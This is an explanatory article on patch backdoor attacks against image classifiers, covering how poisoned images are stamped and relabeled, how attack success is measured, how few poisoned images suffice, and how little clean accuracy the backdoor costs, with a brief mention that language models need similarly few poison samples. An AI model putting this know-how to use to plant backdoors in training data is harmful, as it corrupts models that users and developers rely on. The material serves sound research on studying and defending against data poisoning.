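# How poison rate and patch size, position and color affect backdoors in image classifiers

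## What a patch backdoor is and how its success is measured

An image classifier is a model that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten handwritten digits or a few kinds of traffic sign. It learns to do this from a training set of labeled examples. The people who train the model often use examples supplied by others, who could have tampered with them. In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with the examples so that the model works normally on ordinary pictures but assigns a class of the attacker's choosing to any picture that carries a particular mark, called the trigger. The simplest trigger is a patch, a small visible pattern that covers part of the image.

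The US standards agency NIST (2025) names *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) as the first backdoor attack of this kind. The procedure has hardly changed since. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) still describes stamping a patch on images and relabeling them as the standard method.

### Stamping and relabeling

The attacker first chooses a target class, the class to which the model should assign every patched image. The attacker then stamps the patch on some training images, usually from other classes, and changes their labels to the target class. The victim trains on the whole set as usual. Suppose the target class is "deer" and the attacker has stamped a white square on a few hundred pictures of trucks, cats and ships. These pictures have little in common except the square, so the easiest way for the model to fit their false labels is to associate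 the square with "deer". When the attacker later puts the same square on a new picture of a truck, the model classifies it as "deer".

Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, write the stamping step as a weighted average of two images:

x' = (1 − α)·x + α·t

Here x is the original image, t is an image of the same size that contains the patch, and x' is the poisoned image. The mask α gives the patch's opacity at each pixel as a number between 0 and 1, and the multiplication is pixel by pixel.

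For example, the patch could be a white 3×3 square in the bottom right corner of a 32×32-pixel color image. Color values run from 0 (dark) to 255 (bright), so t is 255 in the nine corner pixels. The mask is 1 in those nine pixels and 0 in the other 1,015. A corner pixel with the value 90 becomes (1 − 1)·90 + 1·255 = 255, which is white. A pixel with the same value anywhere else stays at (1 − 0)·90 + 0·t = 90, whatever the value of t there, so the rest of the image doesn't change. With an opacity of 0.2 instead of 1, the corner pixel would become 0.8·90 + 0.2·255 = 123, which is slightly brighter than before. The square's side fraction (its width divided by the image's width) is 3/32, or 9.4%, and its area fraction is 9/1,024, or 0.9%.

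A patch is a static trigger if it has the same appearance and position in every poisoned image. Li and colleagues observed in 2020 that most existing attacks used static triggers.

The amount of poison is hard to compare across papers because they add and measure it differently. The poison count is the number of patched training images, and the poison rate is that count divided by the size of the whole training set. Gu and colleagues added patched copies to the training set and kept the originals, so copies equal to 10% of the original set make up 9.1% of the enlarged one. Other experiments replace clean images with patched ones, which keeps the total fixed. Some papers divide by the size of the target class alone. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, this makes the stated rate ten times higher.

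### Dirty-label and clean-label poisoning

In the recipe above, known as dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes labels, so a picture of a truck enters the training set labeled as a deer. Anyone who looks at the picture and its label can see the mistake. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily a defender could find such pictures. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to score how implausible the labels were in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of them poisoned. The 300 or so most suspicious images included about 20 of the poisoned ones.

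In clean-label poisoning, the attacker patches only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their labels, so no image is visibly mislabeled. This mostly fails with a plain patch. When Turner and colleagues patched a quarter of the target class's images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one choice of target class. They explain that the model can fit a correct label from the rest of the image, without using the patch. They then altered the images slightly before patching them, so that the pictured object was harder to recognize and the patch was easier to learn from.

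NIST still wrote in 2025 that clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones. Recent work has weakened that rule, though not for patches. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate of 95.72% on CIFAR-10 after poisoning only 20 correctly labeled images, or 0.04% of the training set. Its trigger is a faint checkerboard over the whole image that shifts each color value by at most 10 out of 255. A small opaque square gives the model a very different cue, so this result doesn't suggest that 20 correctly labeled images would be enough for a patch.

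### Attack success rate and clean accuracy drop

An attacker wants a backdoor that is successful and inconspicuous, which means a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy drop near zero. The attack success rate is the share of patched test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. The clean accuracy drop is the accuracy of a model trained without poison minus that of the poisoned model, both measured on the same test images without the patch.

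The success rate is measured only on images not already of the target class, because including the others would inflate it. Suppose the target class is "deer", the test set has ten equally large classes, and an accurate model has no backdoor. If we stamp the patch on every test image, the model will still correctly label the deer as "deer". Since deer make up a tenth of the set, the measured success rate would be about 10% even though no attack took place.

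More generally, let s be the true success rate and K the number of equal classes, and assume that the model recognizes all patched images of the target class. Counting every image then gives

counted rate = s·(1 − 1/K) + 1/K

With ten classes, a true success rate of 0% becomes 10%, 50% becomes 55%, and 99% becomes 99.1%. The distortion is largest for attacks that fail or half succeed, and these are the attacks that reveal how much a patch's size or position matters. With 200 classes, a true rate of 0% becomes only 0.5%.

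Papers disagree on whether the attack success rate should count images that already belong to the target class. Turner and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) exclude them. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues include them in *DeBackdoor* (2025) so that the denominator is the same for every class, and note that the difference is small when the success rate is close to 100%. This is true, but the choice matters more at lower success rates.

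Even with the target class left out, the success rate without a backdoor is not zero, because models still misclassify some images. Dey and Islam trained a model on clean labels and tested it on images with a trigger. It classified 0.1% of the trucks as "deer" but 6.1% of the dogs as "cat", since dogs and cats look alike. A 6% success rate would therefore suggest a backdoor for trucks classified as deer, but not for dogs classified as cats. It is safer to run the same patched images through a model trained without poison and report both rates.

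The success rate also does not show how the model classifies patched images that miss the target class. If the model labels a patched truck as a ship, and ship is not the target, the attack counts as a failure even though the model is wrong. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defenses, therefore adds a third measure, robust accuracy, which is the share of patched images that the model still assigns to their true class.

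### The first demonstrations

Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train a model. The customer fixes the network's design and checks the trained model's accuracy on held-out images before accepting it. A dishonest trainer therefore cannot add a second network to detect the patch, so the same weights must both classify clean images accurately and respond to the patch.

Gu and colleagues first tested the attack on MNIST, a set of 28×28 grayscale images of handwritten digits, on which their network trained on clean data reached 99.5% accuracy. One trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, and the other was a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. Each single-target attack labeled patched images of one digit as another digit, and they tried all 90 ordered pairs. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on patched images, measured against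 the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%, so the attack succeeded on at least 99.91% of patched images of the chosen digit. The error was highest when the attack relabeled 1s as 5s. Error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and for some pairs it fell slightly.

In the all-to-all attack, a harder variant, the model had to label each patched digit as the next digit up, so it still had to recognize the original digit. The average error on patched images, measured against these target labels, was 0.56%. Gu and colleagues also varied the number of patched copies in the training set, and error on patched digits fell as the number rose.

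These figures come from a setting that is very favorable to the attacker. Gu and colleagues checked that the bottom right corner of an MNIST image is always dark, so a bright pixel there never occurs by chance. In some runs, they also had to adjust training settings such as the step size before the training error settled. That requires control over training, which an attacker who only adds images to a dataset doesn't have.

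The second test used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The model was a detector that locates a sign and then classifies it. Gu and colleagues used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note on the sign. They scaled the trigger to each sign, so its size and position varied from one photograph to the next. They labeled the patched stop signs "speed limit".

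| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Patched stop signs read as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points with the yellow square and rose with the flower. A customer who looked only at the average would probably accept either model, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square and by 12 points with the bomb.

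The same study shows why it is useful to test a clean network on patched images too. In a separate attack, the yellow square was meant to make the model misclassify signs of any class. The backdoored model classified only 1.3% of the patched signs correctly. But the square also lowered the accuracy of the clean network, which had no backdoor, from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because the sticker hid part of the sign.

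Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored model classified the stop sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph is enough to show that the attack can work on a physical object, but not to estimate how often it does.

### Two ways for a backdoor to meet transfer learning

Most people build large image models through transfer learning rather than training them from scratch. They take a network already trained on other pictures, freeze most of its layers, and retrain the rest on their own data. This saves data and computing time because the early layers detect edges, textures and shapes that are useful for many tasks.

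A backdoor can also come with a downloaded network, as in the last *BadNets* experiment. The user took the backdoored US sign model, froze its convolutional layers (the ones that extract visual features) and retrained the other layers from scratch on clean photographs of Swedish signs in five classes. The resulting model scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs, compared with 72.7% for a model built on a clean US network. Part of the backdoor survived the retraining, and on signs with the patch the model scored 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the model built on the clean network. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of the neurons that responded to the patch by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy dropped to 45.1% on patched signs and 68.3% on clean ones. In the Swedish model, the patch causes errors in general and no longer makes the model assign signs to one chosen class.

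In the opposite case, the downloaded network is clean and the poison is in the user's own retraining data. The frozen layers were never trained on images with the patch, so the retrained layers can use only what the frozen layers happen to detect of it. This constrains the backdoor more than training every layer on poisoned data does.

### A grid of patches, rates and models

The largest controlled comparison of patch properties, by Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), uses that second arrangement. It appears in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a common label for survey papers in computer security). Earlier studies had usually varied one property while fixing the rest, and each had used its own values. *SoK* instead tested every combination of the following.

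| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST, CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet |
| Network | AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet, ResNet-152 |
| Poison rate | 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2% |
| Side fraction of the square patch | 4%, 6%, 8% |
| Position | four corners, middle |
| Color | black, white, green |

TinyImageNet has 200 classes of color photographs and is the hardest of the three datasets. To suit the networks, Abad and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images to 64×64 pixels, the CIFAR-10 images to 128×128 and the TinyImageNet images to 224×224. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the three patches are roughly 5, 8 and 10 pixels wide. All three are small by the standards of the field. The 3×3 square on a 32×32 image in the worked example has a side fraction of 9.4%, which is larger than that of any patch in the grid.

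Abad and colleagues used dirty-label poisoning and replaced clean images with patched ones, so the four rates correspond to 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 images on CIFAR-10. They chose the green at random to avoid the extreme values of black and white, and left it out on MNIST because those images are grayscale. In three of the networks, they froze everything except the last layer and the batch-normalization layers, which rescale signals inside the network. But AlexNet barely learned the backdoor when they trained only its last layer, so they retrained its whole classifier, the block of fully connected layers at the end. They trained for 20 passes over the data and repeated every setting five times.

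By that description, the grid has 1,920 patch settings and 9,600 trained models. The paper reports 11,120 backdoored models in total, including 320 with two other kinds of trigger. The remaining 10,800 match the grid only if it also includes green patches on MNIST.

The choice of data and trigger is typical of the field. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in a later paper also titled *SoK*. Over 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, only about 20% of the papers used the much larger ImageNet-1K, and most evaluations used visible patches and changed labels.

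The paper that reports the 2023 grid does not state whether its patched test set excludes images of the target class. If it includes them, a reported success rate of about 10% on MNIST or CIFAR-10 is what a model with no backdoor would produce. The paper's success-rate formula also has a misprint, a stray "1 −" that makes it give the failure rate instead.

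## How few poisoned images are enough

The lowest poison rate in the 2023 grid was 0.5%, or 250 images on CIFAR-10. Other researchers have planted a patch backdoor using 50 images in the same dataset, and a recent proof shows that one image is enough for some simple models. Much of this range comes from real differences between attacks and models, but some comes from dividing the same number of images by different totals to get the poison rate.

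### One count, two percentages

If an attacker patches 50 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, the poison count is 50 and the poison rate is 0.1%. Each class has 5,000 images, so the same 50 images equal 1% of one class. In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) report the amount of poison as a share of the target class.

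When an attacker poisons only one of K equal-sized classes, the poisoned share of that class is K times the poisoned share of the training set. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so poisoning 10% of one class poisons only 0.01% of the dataset. The difference matters most for clean-label poisoning, where the size of the target class limits how many images the attacker can poison.

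The number of poisoned images matters to an attacker who has to get each one into the dataset. To see how many images one party could supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source for each class supplied between 5 images (for "frog") and 14 (for "dog"). Someone who controlled a single popular source could therefore poison perhaps a tenth of a class collected this way, or about 1% of a ten-class dataset.

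### From thousands of images to fifty

Gu and colleagues reported in 2017 that their MNIST attack succeeded even when patched copies made up 10% of the training set, or roughly 6,000 digits. That turned out to be far above the minimum, which they were not trying to find.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked face recognition with a pair of glasses as the trigger. The glasses work much like a patch because they cover the same part of every face. The researchers added pictures of people wearing them to a training set of about 600,000 faces and labeled the added pictures as the target person. With medium-size glasses, 57 pictures gave an attack success rate of about 90%. That is about 0.01% of the training set, a thousandth of the share in the MNIST experiment. But a face dataset has a separate class for each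 person, so the 57 pictures made up a far larger share of the target person's pictures. The attacker didn't need to know anything about the model or the other training pictures.

Five poisoned images were enough for another attack by Chen and colleagues, in which the trigger is one particular image. A patch takes more examples to teach because it has to work on images the model has never seen, while this attack only requires the model to recognize close variants of the trigger image.

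On CIFAR-10, later experiments have mostly used between 50 and 500 patched images. He, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling*, considered an attacker who has access to only 10%, 5% or 1% of the training set and patches a tenth of those images. The attacker chose which images to patch at random or by a rule meant to make the poison harder to detect. The model was a ResNet-18, a common network with 18 layers.

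| Poison count | Poison rate | Success, random choice | Success, low-confidence choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1% | 99.9% | 93.7% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| 50 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 92.3% |

When the poisoned images were chosen at random, using a tenth as many lowered the attack success rate by only 2.7 points. The smaller number of images may not be the only cause of that drop. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues drew 100 images at random from the entire training set and got 99.9%, higher than the rate for 250 images in the table. The table's narrower pool of images or ordinary variation between training runs could account for a point or two.

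The low-confidence column gives the success rate of a different attack, not of 50 ordinary patched images. The attacker first trains a clean model, then patches only images for which that model's confidence scores (its estimated probabilities) for the true class and the target class are close. This made the poison harder for several defenses to remove, but lowered the success rate by 5 to 6 points. Selection can also raise the success rate. An older rule, which keeps the images that contribute most to the backdoor, reached 99.7% with 50 images.

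He and colleagues explain the loss with a simplified model in two dimensions. The source class is a disc of radius r, and the classifier draws a straight line between the two classes, as far as possible from both. Stamping the patch on an image moves it a distance ε in a fixed direction. The attacker patches and relabels one image, which ends up at a distance D from the center of the disc. The line then runs halfway between this image and the edge of the disc, so its distance from the center is (D + r)/2. At test time, the patch moves the whole disc by ε, and the center of the disc passes the line by

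ε·cos θ − (D + r)/2

where θ is the angle between the direction of the patch's push and the direction from the center to the poisoned image. The attack works better when this number is larger, and so when D is small.

For example, let r = 1 and ε = 2, and let the patch push images straight toward the target class. If the attacker poisons an image at the center of the disc, D is 2, the patch moves the center 0.5 past the line, and about 80% of patched images cross. If the attacker instead poisons the image nearest to the target class, D is 3 and only half of patched images cross. An image near the boundary already resembles the target class, so the model can fit the image's new label with a weaker response to the patch.

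### A search for the minimum

The most direct estimates of the minimum poison rate come from a paper on detecting backdoors, *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, 2025). For each attack, Yang and colleagues used the lowest poison rate that still gave a success rate of about 90%, to make the backdoors as hard to find as possible. They chose a random patch position, kept it fixed within each attack, and averaged the results over ten poisoned models.

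| Dataset | Classes | Patch, in pixels | Poison rate | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3×3 | 0.1% | 50 | 99.9% |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs) | 43 | 3×3 | 0.1% | about 39 | 97.9% |
| Part of TinyImageNet | 40 | 5×5 | 1.0% | 200 | 95.7% |

The CIFAR-10 result agrees well with the 97.2% that He and colleagues got from 50 randomly chosen images. The true minimum is probably lower, since a success rate of 99.9% is well above the goal of 90%. When Yang and colleagues patched images from a single source class and measured success on that class alone, 50 images gave 92.2%. Some of their other poison rates were clearly higher than necessary. In an attack from seven source classes on GTSRB, they used a rate of 3.2% and succeeded every time.

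The table doesn't show why TinyImageNet needed more poison, because the network, the patch and the number of classes all changed along with the dataset. It also covers only opaque patches. The CIFAR-10 experiments with a 3×3 patch at an opacity of 0.2 used a poison rate of 5%, fifty times the rate for the opaque patch.

### Does the count or the share matter as data grow?

An attacker who needs 50 poisoned images in a training set of 50,000 would need 3,000 in a set of 3 million if success depends on the poisoned share, but still only 50 if it depends on the number of poisoned images.

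Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share of poisoned images at 1% and enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set from 500 to 50,000 images. They tested four attacks, none of which was the plain relabeled patch. The clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues alters correctly labeled images and then patches them. In the hidden-trigger attack, the training images carry no visible patch. The attacker alters them so that the network represents them as if they had one, and shows the patch only at test time. The other two attacks, feature collision and convex polytope, use no trigger and try to make the model misclassify one chosen picture. The success rates below are the shares of trials in which the attack worked.

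| Poisoned / all training images | Clean-label patch | Hidden trigger | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 / 500 | 6% | 26% | 46% | 100% |
| 50 / 5,000 | 10% | 50% | 63% | 88% |
| 200 / 20,000 | 4% | 56% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 / 30,000 | 30% | 59% | 72% | 55% |
| 400 / 40,000 | 68% | 62% | 80% | 43% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 92% | 53% | 78% | 26% |

Success varies within each column, so the share alone does not determine it. One attack gets steadily weaker, two get stronger and then level off, and the clean-label patch fails with up to 200 images, then reaches 92% success. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that a percentage is not enough to compare attacks on datasets of different sizes.

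The clean-label column is the closest to an ordinary patch, but it is weak evidence for a minimum count of a few hundred, because the amount of training grew along with the count. With batches of 128 images and 100 passes over the data, a training set of 500 images gives the model about 400 weight updates, while one of 50,000 gives it about 39,000. The model trained on more data also learns the clean task much better. In a second version of the experiment, all four attacks targeted the same network with frozen layers, and the clean-label patch never got above 5% at any training set size.

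Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, did the reverse, keeping the number of poisoned images fixed while the dataset grew. They used models designed like CLIP, which learns from captioned pictures. One network turns each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for each caption. Training makes the embeddings of matching pictures and captions more similar. To classify a picture, the user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the class whose caption has the embedding most similar to the picture's. Since there are no labels to change, the attacker adds the patch to various pictures and pairs them with captions that mention the target class.

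The patch was a 16×16 checkerboard in the upper left corner of 224×224-pixel pictures. With 300 patched pictures among 3 million, or 0.01%, the attack succeeded about 50% of the time. Attacking one particular picture again took much less poison. Three poisoned examples in the same dataset worked 40% of the time.

Measuring success rates in this way took close to 10,000 hours of processor time. For the experiment on dataset size, Carlini and Terzis therefore used a cheaper measure, the backdoor z-score:

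z = (average similarity of two patched pictures − average similarity of two clean pictures) / spread of the clean similarities

In one poisoned model, the embeddings of pairs of clean pictures had an average similarity of 0.1, and those of pairs of patched pictures 0.78, a difference of about five standard deviations. A high z-score means that the patch largely determines the embedding, whatever else is in the picture. It usually goes with a successful attack but doesn't guarantee one, because the embeddings of patched pictures could be close together and still be nearer to the caption of another class than to the target's.

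With 300 patched pictures, the z-score stayed about the same as the dataset grew from 50,000 examples to 3 million, although the share of poison fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75 patched pictures, the z-score held steady up to a million examples but dropped at 2 and 3 million. Carlini and Terzis infer that once the model has seen enough patched examples, the dataset can grow without weakening the attack. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a similar near-constant number of poisoned samples for language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

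The same results would also fit a very low minimum share of poisoned pictures. The 300 pictures always made up at least 0.01% of the data. The attack weakened in the range covered by the 75 pictures, from 0.0075% of a million examples to 0.0025% of 3 million. Testing 300 patched pictures among 12 million, the same share as 75 among 3 million, would separate the two explanations, but Carlini and Terzis considered larger datasets too expensive to try. Their results do rule out a minimum share as high as the 0.1% that worked on CIFAR-10.

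There is also reason to expect the number of poisoned images to matter more than their share of the training set. Clean images almost never contain the patch, so adding more of them should do little to weaken the link the model learns between the patch and the target class. If the number of passes over the data stays the same, training also uses each poisoned image the same number of times, however many clean images there are.

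### A proof that one example can be enough

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved that one poisoned example can be enough under certain conditions. Their attacker doesn't see the other training examples and knows only a few general facts about them, such as how many there are and how large they can be. However, the proof requires the poisoned example to be large.

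The simplest case is a linear classifier with two classes. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results, which we can write as f·x for weights f and input x. If the total is zero or more, it assigns the target class. The attacker adds one training example, x_p, with the target label. This example is a random pattern over all the input values, scaled to a length r. (The length of an image is the square root of the sum of its squared values.)

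Training adjusts the weights to give every example a total on the correct side of zero by at least 1, while keeping the weights small. A constant C sets how much meeting this margin matters relative to keeping the weights small. After training, the weights are a sum of training examples, each multiplied by a number between −C and C. For an example that misses the margin, that number is either C or −C.

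Suppose that the poisoned example has missed it. It then adds C·r² to its own total. Each of the n clean examples can subtract at most C·τRr, where R is the largest length of a clean example and τ is a limit on how closely any of them lines up with the random pattern (the cosine of the angle between them). So

f·x_p ≥ C·(r² − nτRr)

If the right side is greater than 1, the poisoned example hasn't missed the margin after all, which contradicts the assumption. The model must therefore learn the poisoned example whenever

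r > ½·(nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C))

At test time, the attacker adds B·x_p to an image, where B is the largest absolute value of the model's total on any clean image. The new total is at least −B + B·1 = 0, so the model assigns the target class.

The poisoned example has to get longer as the dataset grows, because the formula includes the training-set size n. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a random pattern of that size and 50,000 clean images, τ would have to be about 0.09 to cover all the images with 95% probability. The formula then requires a poisoned example about 4,500 times as long as the longest clean image. This is a worst case, because the proof allows for every clean image counteracting the poison as strongly as possible, while in real data most of these effects cancel out.

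In practice, much shorter examples worked. Peinemann and colleagues trained a network to separate the vehicles in CIFAR-10 from the animals, using all 50,000 images and one poisoned example no longer than the longest clean image. The attack succeeded on every test image, but the pattern they added at test time was about four times as long as the longest clean image. An ordinary image file can't store that pattern because its color values stop at 255.

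For neural networks, the proof also requires fully connected layers with ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The networks can't have bias terms, the constants that most networks add in each layer. Without them, doubling the input doubles the output, so a large enough multiple of the poisoned pattern outweighs the image underneath. The layers also have to be very wide, and training can change their weights only by a limited amount. Most image classifiers are convolutional networks with bias terms or batch normalization, so the proof doesn't cover them.

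A stamped photograph is also a different kind of poison from x_p. A patched truck is unchanged outside a small square, so it lines up closely with the thousands of clean trucks in the training set, and training on those pushes the model to classify it as a truck. The patch itself can be no brighter than white. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that one stamped photograph would be enough, though the experiments with 50 images don't rule it out.

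One special case of the theorem does come close to a patch. If the clean data never vary in some direction, for instance at a pixel that is always dark, an attacker who uses that direction has τ = 0. The formula then no longer depends on the training-set size, and for a linear classifier any length above 1/√C is enough. This is an exact version of the argument that clean images without the patch do little to weaken the backdoor. It applies to the corner of the MNIST images where Gu and colleagues put their bright pixel, but not to color photographs, where every corner varies.

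### Network design and frozen layers

The number of images an attacker needs also depends on the model. In the 2023 grid, Abad and colleagues found that VGG-19 was usually the easiest of the four networks to backdoor. The attack's success rate on AlexNet stayed near 0% when they retrained only its last layer. The attack became easier when they trained networks from scratch instead of reusing frozen layers.

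They attribute these differences to capacity, roughly the number of weights a network can adjust. A network with more capacity has more room to learn the patch as well as the clean task. Carlini and Terzis provide good evidence for this. They trained image-text models of a single design in several sizes on poisoned data, with eight models for each size. The models with 1 million weights never learned the backdoor. With 5 million, the z-score was sometimes 5.4 and sometimes 0.3. With 30 million, it was always between 5.1 and 5.9.

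Capacity doesn't explain the grid as well. VGG-19 is the largest of the four networks, with about 140 million weights in its standard form, but almost all of them were frozen and so couldn't learn the patch. The last layers of VGG-19 and AlexNet both take 4,096 inputs, so with ten classes each has 40,970 adjustable weights. Some versions of VGG-19 also have batch-normalization layers, which add about 11,000 more. The two networks therefore had similar numbers of adjustable weights, yet VGG-19 learned the backdoor easily and AlexNet hardly learned it at all.

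The information that the frozen layers pass to the trainable ones probably matters more than the number of trainable weights. When Abad and colleagues retrained AlexNet's whole classifier, the network learned the backdoor even though its feature layers were still frozen. The feature layers must have passed on information about the patch, and when only the last layer was trained, the frozen part of the classifier must have lost most of that information before it reached that layer. Retraining the whole classifier also raised the number of trainable weights from about 41,000 to about 55 million, so this comparison alone can't rule out capacity as the cause. The comparison with VGG-19 makes capacity less likely to be the main cause.

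VGG is not easier to backdoor in general, either. He et al. trained a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19, from scratch on data that included 100 randomly chosen poisoned images. With a plain patch, the attack success rates were almost equal, at 99.9% for ResNet-18 and 99.7% for VGG-16. With a faint pattern over the whole image, the rate was lower for VGG-16 (81.6%) than for ResNet-18 (89.7%).

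AlexNet isn't always resistant. When Schwarzschild and colleagues used the hidden-trigger attack on a modified AlexNet and retrained only its last layer, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 18% on a ResNet-18. The attacker designs the poisoned images around features that the frozen layers detect, so success depends less on whether those layers respond well to a small square.

Schwarzschild and colleagues also found that training from scratch made a ResNet-18 more vulnerable to the clean-label patch attack. The attack succeeded in 80% of trials when they trained the network this way, and in 2% when they froze feature layers pretrained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. The low counts from He and colleagues also come from networks trained from scratch, so an attacker may need more poisoned images when a user retrains only the last layer of a downloaded network.

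Even for a network trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed depends on ordinary training choices. Schwarzschild and colleagues achieved an 86% success rate with 500 poisoned images in the baseline version of the clean-label attack. When they standardized the pixel values and added random flips and crops during training, the rate fell to 1%.

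## What the backdoor costs in accuracy on clean images

In most experiments, a patch backdoor lowers a classifier's accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point. The loss can be larger if the patch is hard for the model to detect, or if the relabeled images make up a large share of one class.

### Measured drops

The 2023 grid has the broadest set of measurements. For each dataset, network and poison rate, Abad and colleagues averaged the clean accuracy of all the poisoned models and compared it with the average for five models trained without poison. The table shows the change in accuracy from no poison to a 2% poison rate, the highest in the grid.

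| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98.50% → 98.31% | 85.17% → 84.40% | 21.73% → 20.89% |
| GoogLeNet | 98.75% → 98.58% | 92.54% → 92.18% | 70.07% → 69.79% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.83% → 98.19% | 96.88% → 96.56% | 83.96% → 81.90% |
| VGG-19 | 99.09% → 99.30% | 93.02% → 92.77% | 72.66% → 72.33% |

Only ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet lost more than one point of accuracy. It lost 1.06 points at a poison rate of 0.5% and 2.06 points at 2%. VGG-19 improved slightly on MNIST, but the accuracy of its clean models varied by more than the improvement.

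The drop in clean accuracy usually grew with the poison rate. Abad and colleagues suspect that it is also larger for large datasets and strong models, but their evidence is mostly the one large drop. By contrast, GoogLeNet lost less accuracy on TinyImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-152 lost twice as much on MNIST as on CIFAR-10.

Each CIFAR-10 average covers 45 combinations of patch size, position and color, so it doesn't show whether a larger or brighter patch lowers accuracy more. The averages also include both backdoors that worked and ones that failed. For ResNet-152 on TinyImageNet, the spread in accuracy grew from 0.19 points without poison to 0.99 points at a poison rate of 2%, so some patches may have lowered accuracy much more than others.

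Clean accuracy still drops only modestly at higher poison rates. *TEN-GUARD* (2024), a paper on detecting backdoors, compares 275 clean ResNet-18 models with 275 that were backdoored by poisoning 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with a white patch. Average accuracy on clean images was 92.12% for the clean models and 90.78% for the backdoored ones, a drop of 1.34 points. The attack success rate was 98.89%.

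A smaller CIFAR-10 study, *Research on Impact of Backdoor Poisoning Ratio on Deep Learning Model* (2025), proposes a "necessary poisoning ratio" of 20% to 30%, the range in which the attack succeeds often without losing too much clean accuracy. As the poison rate rose, accuracy fell from 73% to 71% on average and the success rate climbed to about 81%. Much lower rates can be enough on CIFAR-10, since He and colleagues reached 97.2% success with a rate of 0.1%. The proposed range applies to this study's model, which was nearly 20 points less accurate than the *TEN-GUARD* models and learned the backdoor less well despite far more poison.

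The trigger's pattern can greatly change the attack's success rate while clean accuracy stays almost the same. In 2020, Truong and colleagues trained NasNet on CIFAR-10 with four triggers: a black square in a fixed place, the same square in random places, faint stripes, and a faint pattern over the whole image. They poisoned 10% of the target class, which is 1% of the training set. The success rate ranged from 6% to 74%, but clean accuracy was always 92% or 93%.

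ResNet-50 was an exception. Its clean accuracy was 69% with the stripes and 74% with each of the other triggers. The stripes also had the highest attack success rate, at 90%. When Truong and colleagues retrained the model poisoned with stripes on a small clean dataset, the success rate fell to 6% and clean accuracy rose to 74%. The stripes therefore probably lowered clean accuracy by about five points, but there is no figure for a model trained without poison to confirm this.

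### Why the cost is usually small

False labels normally damage a classifier because similar images then have conflicting labels. If some trucks are labeled "truck" and others "deer", the model can fit both groups only by memorizing individual pictures. A patch removes this conflict because the model can learn to label trucks "deer" only when they have a white square in the corner, an exception that doesn't apply to clean trucks.

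Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, compared false labels with and without a patch. They used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing. In one experiment, they gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. In the other, they stamped a 3×3 white square on the same number of images and labeled them all as class 0. The table gives the drop in clean accuracy when they altered 20% of the training set.

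| Dataset | Model | Drop, wrong labels only | Drop, patch and target label | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 7.05 points | 0.25 points | 98.8% |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 4.95 points | 1.15 points | 99.6% |
| MNIST | Random forest | 0.75 points | 0.50 points | 100% |
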